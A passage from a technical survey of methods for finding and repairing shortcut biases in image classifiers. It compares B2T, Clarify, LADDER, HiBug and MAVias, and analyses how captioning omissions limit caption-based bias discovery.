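A class can also have several biases. B2T's formula can give high scores to words for two different biases, but B2T cannot separate them, and the rarer one will tend to rank lower. *ViG-Bias* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that B2T's keywords reflect only the dominant bias. Its remedy addresses a different weakness, which is that a caption may describe parts of the image that the classifier ignored. Adding visual explanations, which mark the regions that influenced the classifier, raised the accuracy of B2T's slices from 92.0% to 97.0% on Waterbirds and from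 64.0% to 70.0% on CelebA.

The most detailed criticism comes from Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*. They had found shortcuts in 31 ImageNet classes by inspecting a classifier's errors, and they ran B2T on these classes to see whether it would find the same ones. Their own description was never B2T's top keyword, and it was among the top ten in only five classes. Some examples:

| Class | B2T's top keyword | Images with the keyword | Accuracy on them | Lee and colleagues' description |
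|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bighorn | goat | 17 | 5.9% | rocky hillside |
| Academic gown | person | 24 | 25.0% | many people in robes |
| Rifle | person | 14 | 14.3% | wooden barrel |
| Spotlight | street lamp | 1 | 0.0% | shining |

Keywords taken from the captions of misclassified images can have two problems. Many top keywords describe something close to the class itself, such as "goat" for a wild sheep. This may explain why the classifier confuses similar animals, but it doesn't reveal a misleading cue. Other keywords cover very few images. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and "street lamp" appears in just one caption. Because that image was misclassified, the accuracy for "street lamp" had to be 0%.

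Lee and colleagues also split each class by how well its images matched a description, then measured accuracy on the harder part. Accuracy there averaged 21.1% with their own descriptions and rose to 28.7% after retraining. With B2T's top keywords, it averaged 45.2% and fell slightly, to 44.3%, after retraining with those keywords.

The comparison favours the human descriptions in several ways. Lee and colleagues chose the classes because they had already found something there. They also wrote their descriptions while looking at the validation images on which they later measured accuracy, so the 21.1% is probably somewhat too low and part of the later gain may come from that selection, though the pattern of lower accuracy persisted on ImageNet-V2, a separately collected test set. B2T could not always match a description word for word, since its keywords have at most three words and "many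 people in robes" has four. Its list for that class included "graduation" and "graduates" lower down, which suggest much the same scenes. Some of the human descriptions are open to the same objection as "goat", including "tea cup" for cups and "shaggy dog" for the briard, a shaggy breed.

Even so, the criticism of the automatic ranking holds, because a user who accepted the top keyword for each class would often learn nothing useful. Someone has to read the keyword list and look at the images.

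### Letting a person write the description

In Clarify, the system that Lee and colleagues built, that person writes the description. The screen shows images of one class, with those the classifier got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The user completes a sentence about what the AI often gets wrong, for instance with "forest". CLIP then measures how similar each image is to the phrase, and the system reports how well a threshold on that similarity separates errors from correct answers:

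$$\text{error score} = 2 \times (\text{Acc} - 0.5)$$

Acc is the average of the share of errors above the threshold and the share of correctly classified images below it, at the threshold where this average is highest. If "forest" picks out 80% of the errors and leaves out 70% of the correctly classified images, Acc is 0.75 and the error score is 0.5. The error score ranges from 0 for a useless phrase to 1 for a perfect one. The user can try other phrases and immediately see whether they score higher. The system then uses the best phrase to divide the training images of that class into two groups, and retrains the classifier's last layer on whichever group currently has the higher loss.

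Lee and colleagues tested Clarify with 26 people who had some programming experience but didn't necessarily know anything about machine learning. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. All the classifiers below use the same CLIP image vectors, and the figures are percentages:

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
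| Ordinary | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| With true group labels | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The gain on CelebA is large, though giving both classes equal weight already raises worst-group accuracy there to 65.8%. On Waterbirds, the typical participant raised worst-group accuracy by about six points but lowered average accuracy by twelve. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they count only each participant's best phrase, judged by worst-group accuracy. Identifying that phrase requires the group labels that Clarify is meant to replace.

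Participants also noticed that the classifier consistently missed people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair. The only hair-related keyword in Kim and colleagues' B2T list for the blond class is "hair", which scores 0.02. A person comparing the two sets of images can see a difference in shade even if no caption describes it. It is hard to say whether these errors show a bias or just uncertainty about which shades count as blond.

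Clarify uses CLIP to compare the user's words with the images, so it shares CLIP's weaknesses, including poor coverage of medical images. B2T also struggles with medical images, and ClipCap's captions for chest X-rays mention broken noses. Lee and colleagues found that some participants gave answers that were too general or only described the class, and that others noticed only large, obvious objects. Like B2T, Clarify can't capture failures that take specialist knowledge to recognise or that are hard to describe briefly.

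Inspecting classes one by one also takes time, so Lee and colleagues used captions to reduce the work on ImageNet. They removed classes with very high or very low accuracy, then captioned the images of the remaining classes, extracted up to 50 keywords for each class and kept the 100 classes whose keywords best predicted errors. While writing a description, they could see the top ten keywords for the class.

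## What does a language model add to bias discovery?

In B2T, a person has to read the keywords, look at the images and work out what they have in common. LADDER, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, gives most of that work to an LLM, which reads whole sentences and lists attributes that the classifier may rely on. Much of the result still depends on the earlier steps that select those sentences.

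### From the classifier's features to sentences

LADDER starts from the classifier's features, the numbers Φ(x) that the network computes for an image *x* just before its last layer turns them into a label. These numbers have no direct relation to words. The first step therefore fits an affine map π, a matrix *W* plus a shift *b*, which uses an image's features to predict its vector in a joint image-text embedding:

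$$\pi(\Phi(x)) = W^{\top}\Phi(x) + b, \qquad (W, b) = \arg\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ \lVert W^{\top}\Phi(x) + b - \Psi^I(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $\Psi^I(x)$ is the embedding's own vector for the image, and the sum runs over the *n* training images. The embedding is CLIP for photographs and a medical equivalent for chest X-rays and mammograms. This ordinary linear regression is used to describe what the classifier represents. Domino instead clusters CLIP's image vectors directly, so it can form a cluster around something the classifier ignores.

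The second step takes one class and subtracts the average for its misclassified images from the average for its correctly classified ones:

$$\Delta = W^{\top}\left(\bar{\Phi}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{\Phi}_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

The shift *b* appears in both averages and cancels out. LADDER then ranks every sentence *t* in a text corpus by the dot product of its text vector with Δ, and keeps the top 200 for photographs or the top 100 for medical images. The sentences don't have to describe the images being examined. For photographs they are automatically generated captions, and for chest X-rays they come from radiologists' reports in a separate collection.

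As in Domino, the subtraction removes what the whole class has in common. Sentences about a collapsed lung fit both groups of pneumothorax images, so they score low. Sentences about a chest tube score high if tubes are more common among the correctly classified images.

### What the LLM receives and returns

The LLM receives only text. The prompt gives the task and the type of image, explains how LADDER selected the sentences, and describes them as representing features present in the correctly classified images but missing from the misclassified ones. The LLM has to return a list of hypotheses of the form "the classifier is biased toward" some attribute, with five test sentences for each. Ghosh and colleagues kept dataset names and giveaway words such as "water", "gender" and "tube" out of the prompt.

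In MetaShift, for example, the dogs are mostly outdoors, and the top sentences for them included "a man walking a group of dogs on a leash" and "a dog playing in the water at the beach". The LLM condensed these top sentences into five hypotheses: sports objects, beaches, dogs in motion, dogs with something in their mouths, and dogs on leashes. It then wrote test sentences for each hypothesis, such as "A dog digging a hole in the sand at the beach." for beaches. None of the five hypotheses is simply "outdoors", so the reader still has to infer it, though the inference is easy.

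To test a hypothesis *H*, LADDER averages the vectors of its five sentences into one vector $t_H$ and scores each image of the class:

$$s_H(x) = \pi(\Phi(x)) \cdot t_H$$

Images that score below a threshold τ presumably lack the attribute, and they form the candidate slice. LADDER accepts the slice if its error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%.

### The chest tube

GPT-4o proposed several hypotheses from the 100 report sentences retrieved for pneumothorax in the NIH X-rays. The three closest to the known bias were the presence of chest tubes, loculated pneumothorax (air trapped in a pocket), and the pneumothorax's size and extent. LADDER then split the pneumothorax images by their similarity to the chest-tube sentences. The classifier recognised about 98% of the cases with tubes and 31% of those without. Another version of the paper gives 97.7% and 48.1%.

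The hypothesis is right, since radiologists had found the same correlation by hand, but the size of the gap is doubtful. When Ghosh and colleagues measured accuracy with separate annotations of the tubes, the ordinarily trained network recognised 60.3% of the patients without one. That is much better than either version's figure for the slice. The evaluation images may differ, and the annotations may contain errors, but the way LADDER splits the images could also exaggerate the gap. Averaging the scores over the two groups gives

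$$\text{mean } s_H(\text{correct}) - \text{mean } s_H(\text{wrong}) = \Delta \cdot t_H$$

LADDER picked sentences for their high dot product with Δ, and the LLM's test sentences resemble them. Correctly classified images will therefore tend to score higher than misclassified ones, whatever the sentences are about. This selection partly explains why a low-scoring slice has many errors, so the accuracies are weaker confirmation than they appear.

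The affine map can cause a related problem because LADDER fits it on the training images, where cue and label are correlated. A classifier might recognise waterbirds by their beaks and ignore the background. Since most waterbirds in the training set are on water, the map can still learn to predict water from the beak features, and LADDER might then wrongly name "water" as a bias of this classifier.

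The tube, at least, is not an artefact of one embedding, since Ghosh and colleagues also found it with each of four other medical image-text models. But GPT-4o's training data probably included discussions of chest tubes and pneumothorax classifiers, a standard example in the literature, and leaving "tube" out of the prompt doesn't remove that knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues claim knowledge of the field as one of the advantages of an LLM, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the retrieved sentences contributed.

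### Naming the cue or naming the victims

B2T describes the misclassified images and LADDER the correctly classified ones, so Ghosh and colleagues reverse the subtraction when they report a CLIP score for an attribute *a*:

$$s_{\text{LADDER}}(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) = -\,s_{\text{B2T}}(a)$$

For waterbirds, B2T returns "forest", which describes the images the classifier gets wrong. LADDER returns oceans, lakes and boats, the cues the classifier relies on. For blond celebrities, B2T returns "man", while LADDER's hypotheses include "woman with long hair" and "woman wearing red dress".

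When an attribute has two opposite values that are both easy to name, it hardly matters whether a method describes the images a classifier gets wrong, as B2T does, or the ones it gets right, as LADDER does. It matters for chest tubes, because the patients whom the classifier misses have nothing in common except a missing tube, and a description of an image seldom lists what isn't there. LADDER needs only a sentence that mentions a tube. It has more trouble when a classifier fails because of something added to the picture, such as frost. LADDER would then have to retrieve sentences about clear pictures, and captions seldom mention that a picture is clear.

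The two methods can also give conflicting impressions of the same class. Using B2T, Kim and colleagues found that their classifier recognised only 6.3% of ImageNet's horizontal bars when the caption contained "swings". Using LADDER, Ghosh and colleagues list "playground" as an attribute that helps, with 82.7% accuracy for horizontal bars that match it and 61.4% for the rest. The classifiers may differ, and not every playground has swings, but the figures are also calculated differently. B2T's comes from counting captions, whereas LADDER's comes from a split based on the classifier's own features, which tends to make any retrieved attribute look helpful. Some of LADDER's rows for this class are also probably a copying mistake, because they include "black ant" and "yellow flower", with figures almost identical to those for the class of ants.

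### A relation between two boxes

All the biases so far involve something being present or absent. To test whether sentences can convey more than that, Ghosh and colleagues built a toy dataset from bird photographs. One class contains waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and grebes, and the other contains all remaining species. They pasted a yellow box and a red box onto every picture. The yellow box is to the left of the red one in 95% of the second class's training images, while the positions are random in the waterbird class.

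A tagging model would attach "yellow box" and "red box" to every image in both classes, so neither tag could explain an error. Single keywords also fail, because "a yellow box left of a red box" and "a red box left of a yellow box" contain the same words and differ only in their order, which a sentence preserves.

The classifier learned the shortcut and did worse on images without the usual arrangement of boxes, though its average accuracy was still 85.6%. Ghosh and colleagues had a GPT-4o-based captioner write detailed captions that mentioned the boxes and their positions, then ran LADDER. The first of the five hypotheses was the relative positioning of the red and yellow boxes. Two others were overlapping boxes and the position of the boxes relative to the bird. The remaining two, "small birds" and "birds on branches", were unrelated to the planted cue.

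This result partly answers the doubt about the chest tube, because GPT-4o could not have read about a bias that the researchers had just invented. But it is a single test under favourable conditions. The captioner had to describe the positions, and the retrieval step had to rank the relevant sentences high, which requires an embedding that distinguishes "left of" from "right of". The hypothesis also doesn't specify which box belongs on the left. An ordinary photograph contains many spatial relations, and nothing would prompt a captioner to mention the one that matters.

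### Results across six datasets

Ghosh and colleagues ran LADDER on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, the NIH X-rays and two sets of mammograms, RSNA and VinDr. They examined more than 200 classifiers, which differed in network design and in the data and method of their initial training. In the mammograms, the supposed shortcut is calcification, small deposits of calcium in the breast. That choice is debatable because radiologists treat some kinds of calcification as a sign of cancer. Cancers without calcification are a useful error slice, but relying on calcification isn't necessarily a mistake.

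These are the Precision@10 scores for convolutional networks, the older of the two main designs:

| Slice | Domino | FACTS | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blond men | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cats outdoors | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Dogs indoors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pneumothorax without tube | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Cancer without calcification (RSNA) | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
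| Cancer without calcification (VinDr) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

LADDER performs about as well as the clustering methods on photographs and clearly better on medical images. The comparison doesn't show how much of this lead is due to the LLM, because LADDER differs from Domino and FACTS in three ways: it maps the classifier's features into the embedding, retrieves sentences from a text corpus, and has an LLM read them. Replacing only the LLM with a keyword extractor would separate its contribution from the others.

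Swapping one LLM for another made little difference. GPT-4o was the default, and the researchers also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. The four lists of proposed biases differed somewhat, but all included the ocean and boats for waterbirds, bamboo forest and tree branches for landbirds, and chest tubes for pneumothorax. After repair, GPT-4o and Gemini gave better results than the other two on medical images. One pass by all four models over the six datasets cost $3.05, and LLM fees for all the experiments came to about $28.

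### Repairing several biases at once

LADDER also uses the scores to supply missing group labels. It converts $s_H(x)$ into a probability and labels the image as having the attribute if the probability exceeds 0.5. For each hypothesis, it assembles a balanced set of held-out images and retrains only the classifier's last layer, producing one last layer per hypothesis. It then classifies each new image with the layer whose hypothesis the image matches best.

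The table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for ordinary training, the best of the 14 other repair methods on each dataset, and LADDER. In the medical datasets, the worst group is diseased patients without a tube or calcification.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 62.2 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| NIH | 60.3 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
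| RSNA | 69.8 | 72.3 | 76.4 |
| VinDr | 45.6 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

LADDER's lead over competing methods is large on VinDr, but on CelebA it is within the variation between training runs. Some of those methods need true group labels and LADDER does not, so even a tie is a good result. On CelebA, the repair lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 89.8%.

LADDER's gains in worst-group accuracy are not directly comparable with B2T's, because Kim and colleagues' ordinarily trained classifiers started from a much lower accuracy. B2T therefore appears to gain more, with 28 points on Waterbirds and 43 on CelebA, compared with 22 and 27 for LADDER. But both methods reach about 90% on both datasets. On these benchmarks, a keyword that a person picks from a list seems to work about as well as a set of hypotheses from an LLM.

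Separate last layers should matter more when a classifier has several shortcuts. On UrbanCars, with ordinary training, accuracy fell by 69.2 percentage points when the background and the second object were both misleading. Whac-A-Mole, a repair method that requires a list of the shortcuts in advance, reduced the drop to 5.8 points, and LADDER reduced it to 3.8 without such a list. LADDER's average accuracy was again lower than that of ordinary training, at 92.2% compared with 96.4%.

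Hypotheses can also improve a classifier without retraining. Ghosh and colleagues added the hypothesized attributes to the sentences that a CLIP-type model compares with each image, for instance "a photo of a landbird inside on bamboo forest". Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 68.2% on the NIH X-rays and from 50.4% to 59.0% on Waterbirds, but by less than half a percentage point on CelebA.

### Asking the LLM without showing it the data

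*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) uses the LLM at the start of the process. For a classifier that detects lipstick, the user asks ChatGPT, "Can you list some attributes to describe human appearance?" and gets attributes such as gender, age and hair colour. A vision-language model, BLIP, then identifies the values each attribute takes in a few representative images, and assigns one value per attribute to every image. HiBug then compares accuracy across the values and their combinations. It reports a spurious correlation if the classifier's predictions depend strongly on a value, and a rare case if accuracy is low and the training set contains few such images. HiBug found that the lipstick classifier associated lipstick with women.

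HiBug has an advantage over captions because it can query BLIP about details a captioner may never mention, such as a face having no beard. But it only checks attributes that ChatGPT suggests. Gender is an obvious suggestion for a task involving faces, whereas a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray is not. Ghosh and colleagues similarly criticize attributes derived from a general question, without any text from the dataset, as superficial and possibly incomplete.

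Chen, Li and Xu tested HiBug on problems from the benchmark that accompanied Domino. Among the 457 problems with a correlation above 0.7, HiBug named the exact feature or a synonym in 72.6%, and at least the right attribute, such as "female" where the answer was "male", in 84.9%. The researchers estimate that Domino would be correct about 20% of the time, multiplying its 50% precision by its 41% rate of correct descriptions. This assumes that good slices and good descriptions occur independently, which is unlikely, so the true gap between HiBug and Domino may be smaller.

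*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), the successor to *HiBug*, gives the language model some of the data. A multimodal version of GPT receives pairs of images from the dataset and lists attributes on which they differ. It also answers questions about what makes the task hard, such as which attributes could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The questions cover the main object, the background and properties of the whole image, such as lighting or noise, because earlier methods had concentrated on the object.

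More attributes mean many more combinations to check. Adding a condition to a slice can raise or lower the classifier's accuracy on it, but can never increase the number of images. HiBug2 therefore discards every slice with fewer than ten images and builds larger combinations only from those that remain. If only eight photographs show a dog indoors, for example, it doesn't check black dogs indoors. This made the search 510 times as fast as checking every combination. HiBug2 then removes any slice on which the classifier does better than on the broader slice it came from.

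Chen, Zhao and Xu found about 500 error slices for CLIP this way. But a classifier that is 80% accurate on every kind of image would still get at least half of a ten-image slice wrong about 3% of the time by chance, so the smallest slices need to be checked on new images, as in PRIME.

*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger (2023)* uses Llama 2 to write image descriptions that fit the task. YAKE extracts keywords from these descriptions as candidate attributes, and a proxy model that works on text estimates how much each attribute changes the error. This needs no captions of real images, but the candidates reflect what Llama 2 associates with the task rather than what the dataset contains.

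### Asking which cues should not matter

None of these methods asks the LLM whether an attribute should influence the answer, so a list of hypotheses can mix spurious cues with legitimate ones. LADDER's list for pneumothorax includes chest tubes, which are irrelevant to whether a lung has collapsed. It also includes the size of the pneumothorax, which is relevant, and small ones may be hard to see.

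*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) has a language model judge relevance directly. A tagging model with a vocabulary of over 4,000 words labels each training image, and GPT-4o then picks out the tags that are irrelevant to the class. The prompt treats physical parts and defining features as relevant, and backgrounds, lighting and other objects as irrelevant. For a photograph of a dog, the potential biases include "couch", "pillow" and "neckband", but also "black" and "white", the colours of the dog itself, so the boundary between relevant and irrelevant depends on judgement.

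MAVias doesn't look at a classifier's errors at all. Its tags are candidates, and it acts on them during training without first finding out which ones do harm. It combines an image's irrelevant tags into one sentence, converts the sentence into a vector, and feeds that vector through a small extra layer and the classifier's own last layer. The resulting scores are added to those of the main network:

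$$z = z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{tag}}$$

If the tags alone predict the label, little error remains for the main network to learn from. For example, with two classes and an undecided main network, if the score from the tags is 3 higher for the correct class than for the other, the combined probability of the correct class is about 95%. The training signal is proportional to the remaining 5%, so it is a tenth of what it would be at 50%. The signal stays strong for images whose tags point to the wrong class. An extra loss term keeps either set of scores from dominating the other, and after training the classifier runs without the tags.

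Sarridis and colleagues did examine errors when they evaluated MAVias. They trained an ordinary classifier, kept the irrelevant tags that went with higher accuracy, and grouped images by whether they had these tags. Worst-group accuracy with MAVias was 75.4% on Waterbirds (64.7% for the best of five rival methods), 66.7% on a version of CelebA with a stronger gender correlation (31.5% for the best rival), and 84.4% on UrbanCars (69.0%). The groups come from the same tags that MAVias uses in training, so the test favours it and the figures can't be compared with LADDER's.

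## How much does the result depend on what the captions say?

B2T looks for recurring words in captions and LADDER retrieves sentences from a text corpus, so both have trouble finding a cue that the text rarely mentions. The error model in SPELUNKA, Parent and colleagues' audit of image search, shows how much trouble to expect.

### How captioning errors shrink a difference

Take one attribute and a set of images, a share *p* of which show it. As before, α is the captioner's rate of mentioning the attribute when it is present, and β the rate when it is absent. The expected share of captions that mention it is therefore

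$$m = \alpha p + \beta(1 - p) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,p$$

If α and β are the same for a second set of images, β cancels out when one share is subtracted from the other:

$$m_1 - m_2 = (\alpha - \beta)(p_1 - p_2)$$

Parent and colleagues apply the formula only to image search, but the algebra works for any two sets of images, such as the images of one class that a classifier gets wrong and those it gets right.

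Suppose a classifier gets 200 waterbirds wrong and another 200 right. Two attributes each appear in 60% of the wrong set and 10% of the right set. One is a forest background, which the captioner mentions in 90% of the images that show it and 2% of those that don't. The other is a metal ring on the bird's leg, which the captioner mentions in 5% of the images that show it and 1% of those that don't. The standard error in the table is how much the gap typically varies by chance.

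| | Forest | Leg ring |
|---|---|---|
| Captions mentioning it, wrong set | 54.8% | 3.4% |
| Captions mentioning it, right set | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Expected gap | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Standard error | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Gap in standard errors | 10.6 | 1.3 |

The forest would stand out. The leg ring is just as closely linked to the errors, but only about seven captions mention it in one set and three in the other. That gap is 1.3 standard errors, and roughly one in ten irrelevant words would show a gap at least that large in the same direction by chance, so the leg ring would not stand out in a long list. Each set would need about 470 images for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. SPELUNKA would probably not test the leg ring, because the method excludes anything that appears fewer than ten times, and the expected number of mentions here is 9.6.

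Parent and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite samples. For sets of *k* and *n* images, the observed difference lies within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k} + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

of (α − β) times the true difference, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For two sets of 200 images and a probability of 95%, ε is about 0.15. The guarantee therefore covers the direction of the forest gap but not that of the leg-ring gap, which would need about 11,000 images in each set. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for any α, β and *p*, and the standard errors are a better guide to what a user would see.

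In one test, the researchers turned half of a collection of television photographs grey and used a CLIP model to search it for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, and SPELUNKA correctly identified "black-and-white" as the strongest bias. This case was easy because the true difference was 50 percentage points and "black-and-white" is a phrase that captioners use. Kim and colleagues used an existing test set with artificial frost that was just as visible, but their captioner described the frost as a window, so α for "frost" must have been close to zero.

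### When the captioner errs more in one set

The proof allows α and β to differ from one attribute to another, but assumes that they are the same in both sets of images. If they aren't, β no longer cancels out and the difference becomes

$$m_1 - m_2 = \left[\beta_1 + (\alpha_1 - \beta_1)p_1\right] - \left[\beta_2 + (\alpha_2 - \beta_2)p_2\right]$$

Suppose 30% of the images in both sets show a boat, and the captioner never mentions a boat that isn't there. If it mentions 90% of the boats in one set and 60% in the other, then 27% of the captions in the first set mention a boat and 18% in the second. The gap is 0.09, though the sets don't actually differ. With 200 images in each set, that gap is 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test of significance.

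Uneven captioning errors can also hide a real difference between two sets of images. If boats appear in 60% of the first set and 40% of the second, and the captioner mentions them in 40% of the boat images in the first set and 60% in the second, then 24% of the captions in each set mention boats.

The rates are quite likely to differ when one set contains wrong predictions and the other contains right ones. Photographs that are dark or cluttered, or that show only small objects, are hard for both classifiers and captioners, so α will often be lower in the set of wrong predictions. The rate of false mentions, β, can also differ. When Kim and colleagues' CLIP classifier mistook ants on flowers for bees, the captioner apparently did too, which would raise β for "bee" among the errors.

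*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* by Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) offers evidence that omissions depend on the image. They compared the captions of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with separate labels of the objects in them. The objects that captions left out were mostly small or medium-sized. Misra and colleagues then built a network that predicts whether a caption for image *I* will contain a given word:

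$$P(\text{mentioned} \mid I) = \alpha(I)\,v(I) + \beta(I)\,\bigl(1 - v(I)\bigr)$$

Here *v(I)* is the estimated probability that the image shows the thing in question. This is the same error model as SPELUNKA's, except that α and β are learned functions of the image instead of fixed numbers. Across 1,000 common words, the mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 100, rose from 34.0 to 36.3. A model with the same number of extra parameters but without this structure scored 33.8. The gain is modest, but it suggests that separating what an image shows from what people mention helps predict captions.

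### What captions habitually leave out

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp" as an example of a correct but incomplete caption. The photograph also shows the cat's markings, a ceramic lamp base, a spiral-bound notebook and the grain of the wood. A classifier could use any of these as a shortcut, and a method that relies on this caption would miss them all.

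*PatchGate* (Ko, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports what percentage of the visible objects in a set of test photographs several models mentioned in their captions. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 49.4%, the larger version 50.8%, and a version of Qwen2.5-VL 58.8%. These figures are roughly the average α for objects, though α for any particular object could be much higher or lower.

In the same tests, 7.5% of the objects mentioned by the smaller LLaVA model and 4.1% of those mentioned by Qwen2.5-VL were not in the picture. These percentages are shares of all mentions, whereas β is a share of the images without the object. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a truck and the captioner mentions 25 of them. If 7.5% of all its mentions of trucks are false, it wrongly mentions about two trucks in the other 950 photographs, so β is about 0.2%. For most objects, failing to mention an object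 that is present is therefore a much bigger obstacle than mentioning one that is absent.

A captioner may leave out an object that it has detected. Ko and colleagues took LLaVA's internal representation of each small image patch, before the model had written anything, and converted it into the words it most resembled. Among objects the caption didn't mention, these words distinguished objects that were in the image from objects that weren't, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.890, where 0.5 is chance. Using the same words to steer the captions raised the share of visible objects mentioned from 49.4% to 56.0%.

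People also leave out what is typical. In an example from Misra and colleagues, a caption mentions the colour of a yellow scooter but not of yellow bananas. A spurious cue is by definition typical of its class in the training data, so captions may leave it out too. A caption might mention that a waterbird is in a forest but not that it is on water. That would favour B2T, which describes the exceptions, over LADDER, which describes the cue itself. The effect can't be very strong for backgrounds, though, since LADDER found plenty of captions that mention the ocean.

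Even gender, the attribute behind the best-known bias in CelebA, can be hard to recover from captions. Earlier researchers had assigned gender to COCO photographs by searching the captions for "man" and "woman" and discarding images whose captions contained both. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) compares these labels with direct annotations of the people shown and finds that they were right for only 3,591 of 10,780 images. Some of the failures probably occurred because the rule misses words such as "boy" and "actress", so the figure doesn't measure how often captions indicate gender.

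Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked at four kinds of information that people tend to omit: spatial relations, counts, negations, and what happened before or after the picture. They argue that speakers try to be brief and relevant. "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" and rarely helps the listener, and nobody mentions the parrots that aren't in a photograph. To measure the omissions, they searched several collections for suitable keywords, checked samples of 100 matches by hand and estimated the percentage of texts that contain each kind of information:

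| Collection | Spatial | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, captions from the web | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO, captions by paid annotators | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training text of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Training text of Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the LAION captions. The figures for negation help explain why it is hard to describe patients who have no chest tube. Those for spatial relations suggest that LADDER's success with the red and yellow boxes depended on an unusually detailed captioner. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text, and Kamath and colleagues found that many of the counts and positions in that text were wrong. In automatic captions, β can therefore rise along with α, so the captions mention an attribute more often without being much more informative about it.

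Kamath and colleagues also asked people to caption the same 100 photographs with different instructions. With the original COCO instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% referred to an earlier or later event. Instructions that asked for all four kinds of information raised these shares to 52% and 44%. Instructions written for Molmo's training data, which ask for counts and positions, produced more counts and positions but left references to time at 1%. Requiring longer captions mainly added more of what people already tended to mention. A low α is therefore often due to what the writers were asked to describe, and asking for the missing information works better than asking for longer captions.

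### Changing the captioner

Kim and colleagues ran B2T with five captioners: ClipCap, BLIP, CoCa, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The slowest, LLaVA, took 1.90 seconds per image, about 15 times as long as ClipCap. All five led to the keywords "man" for blond celebrities, "forest" and "bamboo" for waterbirds, and "beach" for landbirds. The keywords differed in finer details, with only ClipCap producing "rainforest" and "lake", and the other four producing "boat". Kim and colleagues suggest combining several captioners to get a wider range of keywords.

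The keywords may vary even with the same captioner. "Ocean" is missing from ClipCap's keywords in this comparison, although Kim and colleagues' main results, which also use ClipCap, include it. The scores can also depend on the scoring model. "Face" scores −0.28 for blond celebrities with the original CLIP, which would rule it out as a bias, but it scores above zero with three other models. The strongest keywords, such as "man" and "bamboo forest", score high with all four.

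Ghosh and colleagues tested four captioners with LADDER and measured worst-group accuracy after repair, in per cent:

| Captioner | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 91.6 | 89.2 |
| ClipCap | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 90.3 |

GPT-4o was the best captioner on both datasets, raising worst-group accuracy over BLIP, the default, by 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points. These gains are small compared with the improvement of more than 20 points that LADDER achieves with any of these captioners. They are also not far outside the variation between runs, which for BLIP was ±0.8 points on Waterbirds and ±0.4 on CelebA. ClipCap did slightly better than BLIP on Waterbirds and slightly worse on CelebA, so the ranking of the other captioners probably means little.

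Neither comparison shows that the choice of captioner is unimportant in general. Every captioner often mentions forests, water and gender, so α is high for all three cues and a better captioner could improve the result only slightly. A fairer test would use a cue that some captioners usually mention and others usually miss.

A low α should also hurt B2T more than LADDER. B2T computes its CLIP score from the images, not the captions, but only for words already on its list of 20 keywords. A word that appears in seven of 200 captions would have to compete for a place on that list with words that appear in dozens. LADDER ranks each sentence by its similarity to a direction in the embedding, however rare the sentence's content is in the corpus, so a handful of sentences about a leg ring could in principle reach the top 200. LADDER would still need an embedding that links those sentences to the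 right images. If the text never mentions the cue, both methods fail, unless the LLM guesses it from other clues. Ghosh and colleagues list LADDER's dependence on captions as its first limitation.

### Correlations computed from captions alone

*Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, by Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2024), relies on captions even more heavily. Their method, CSBD, does not need a classifier. It extracts noun phrases from the captions, groups phrases with similar meanings into features, and records which features each caption mentions. It then measures how closely two features go together with the phi coefficient:

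$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\bullet}\,n_{0\bullet}\,n_{\bullet 1}\,n_{\bullet 0}}}$$

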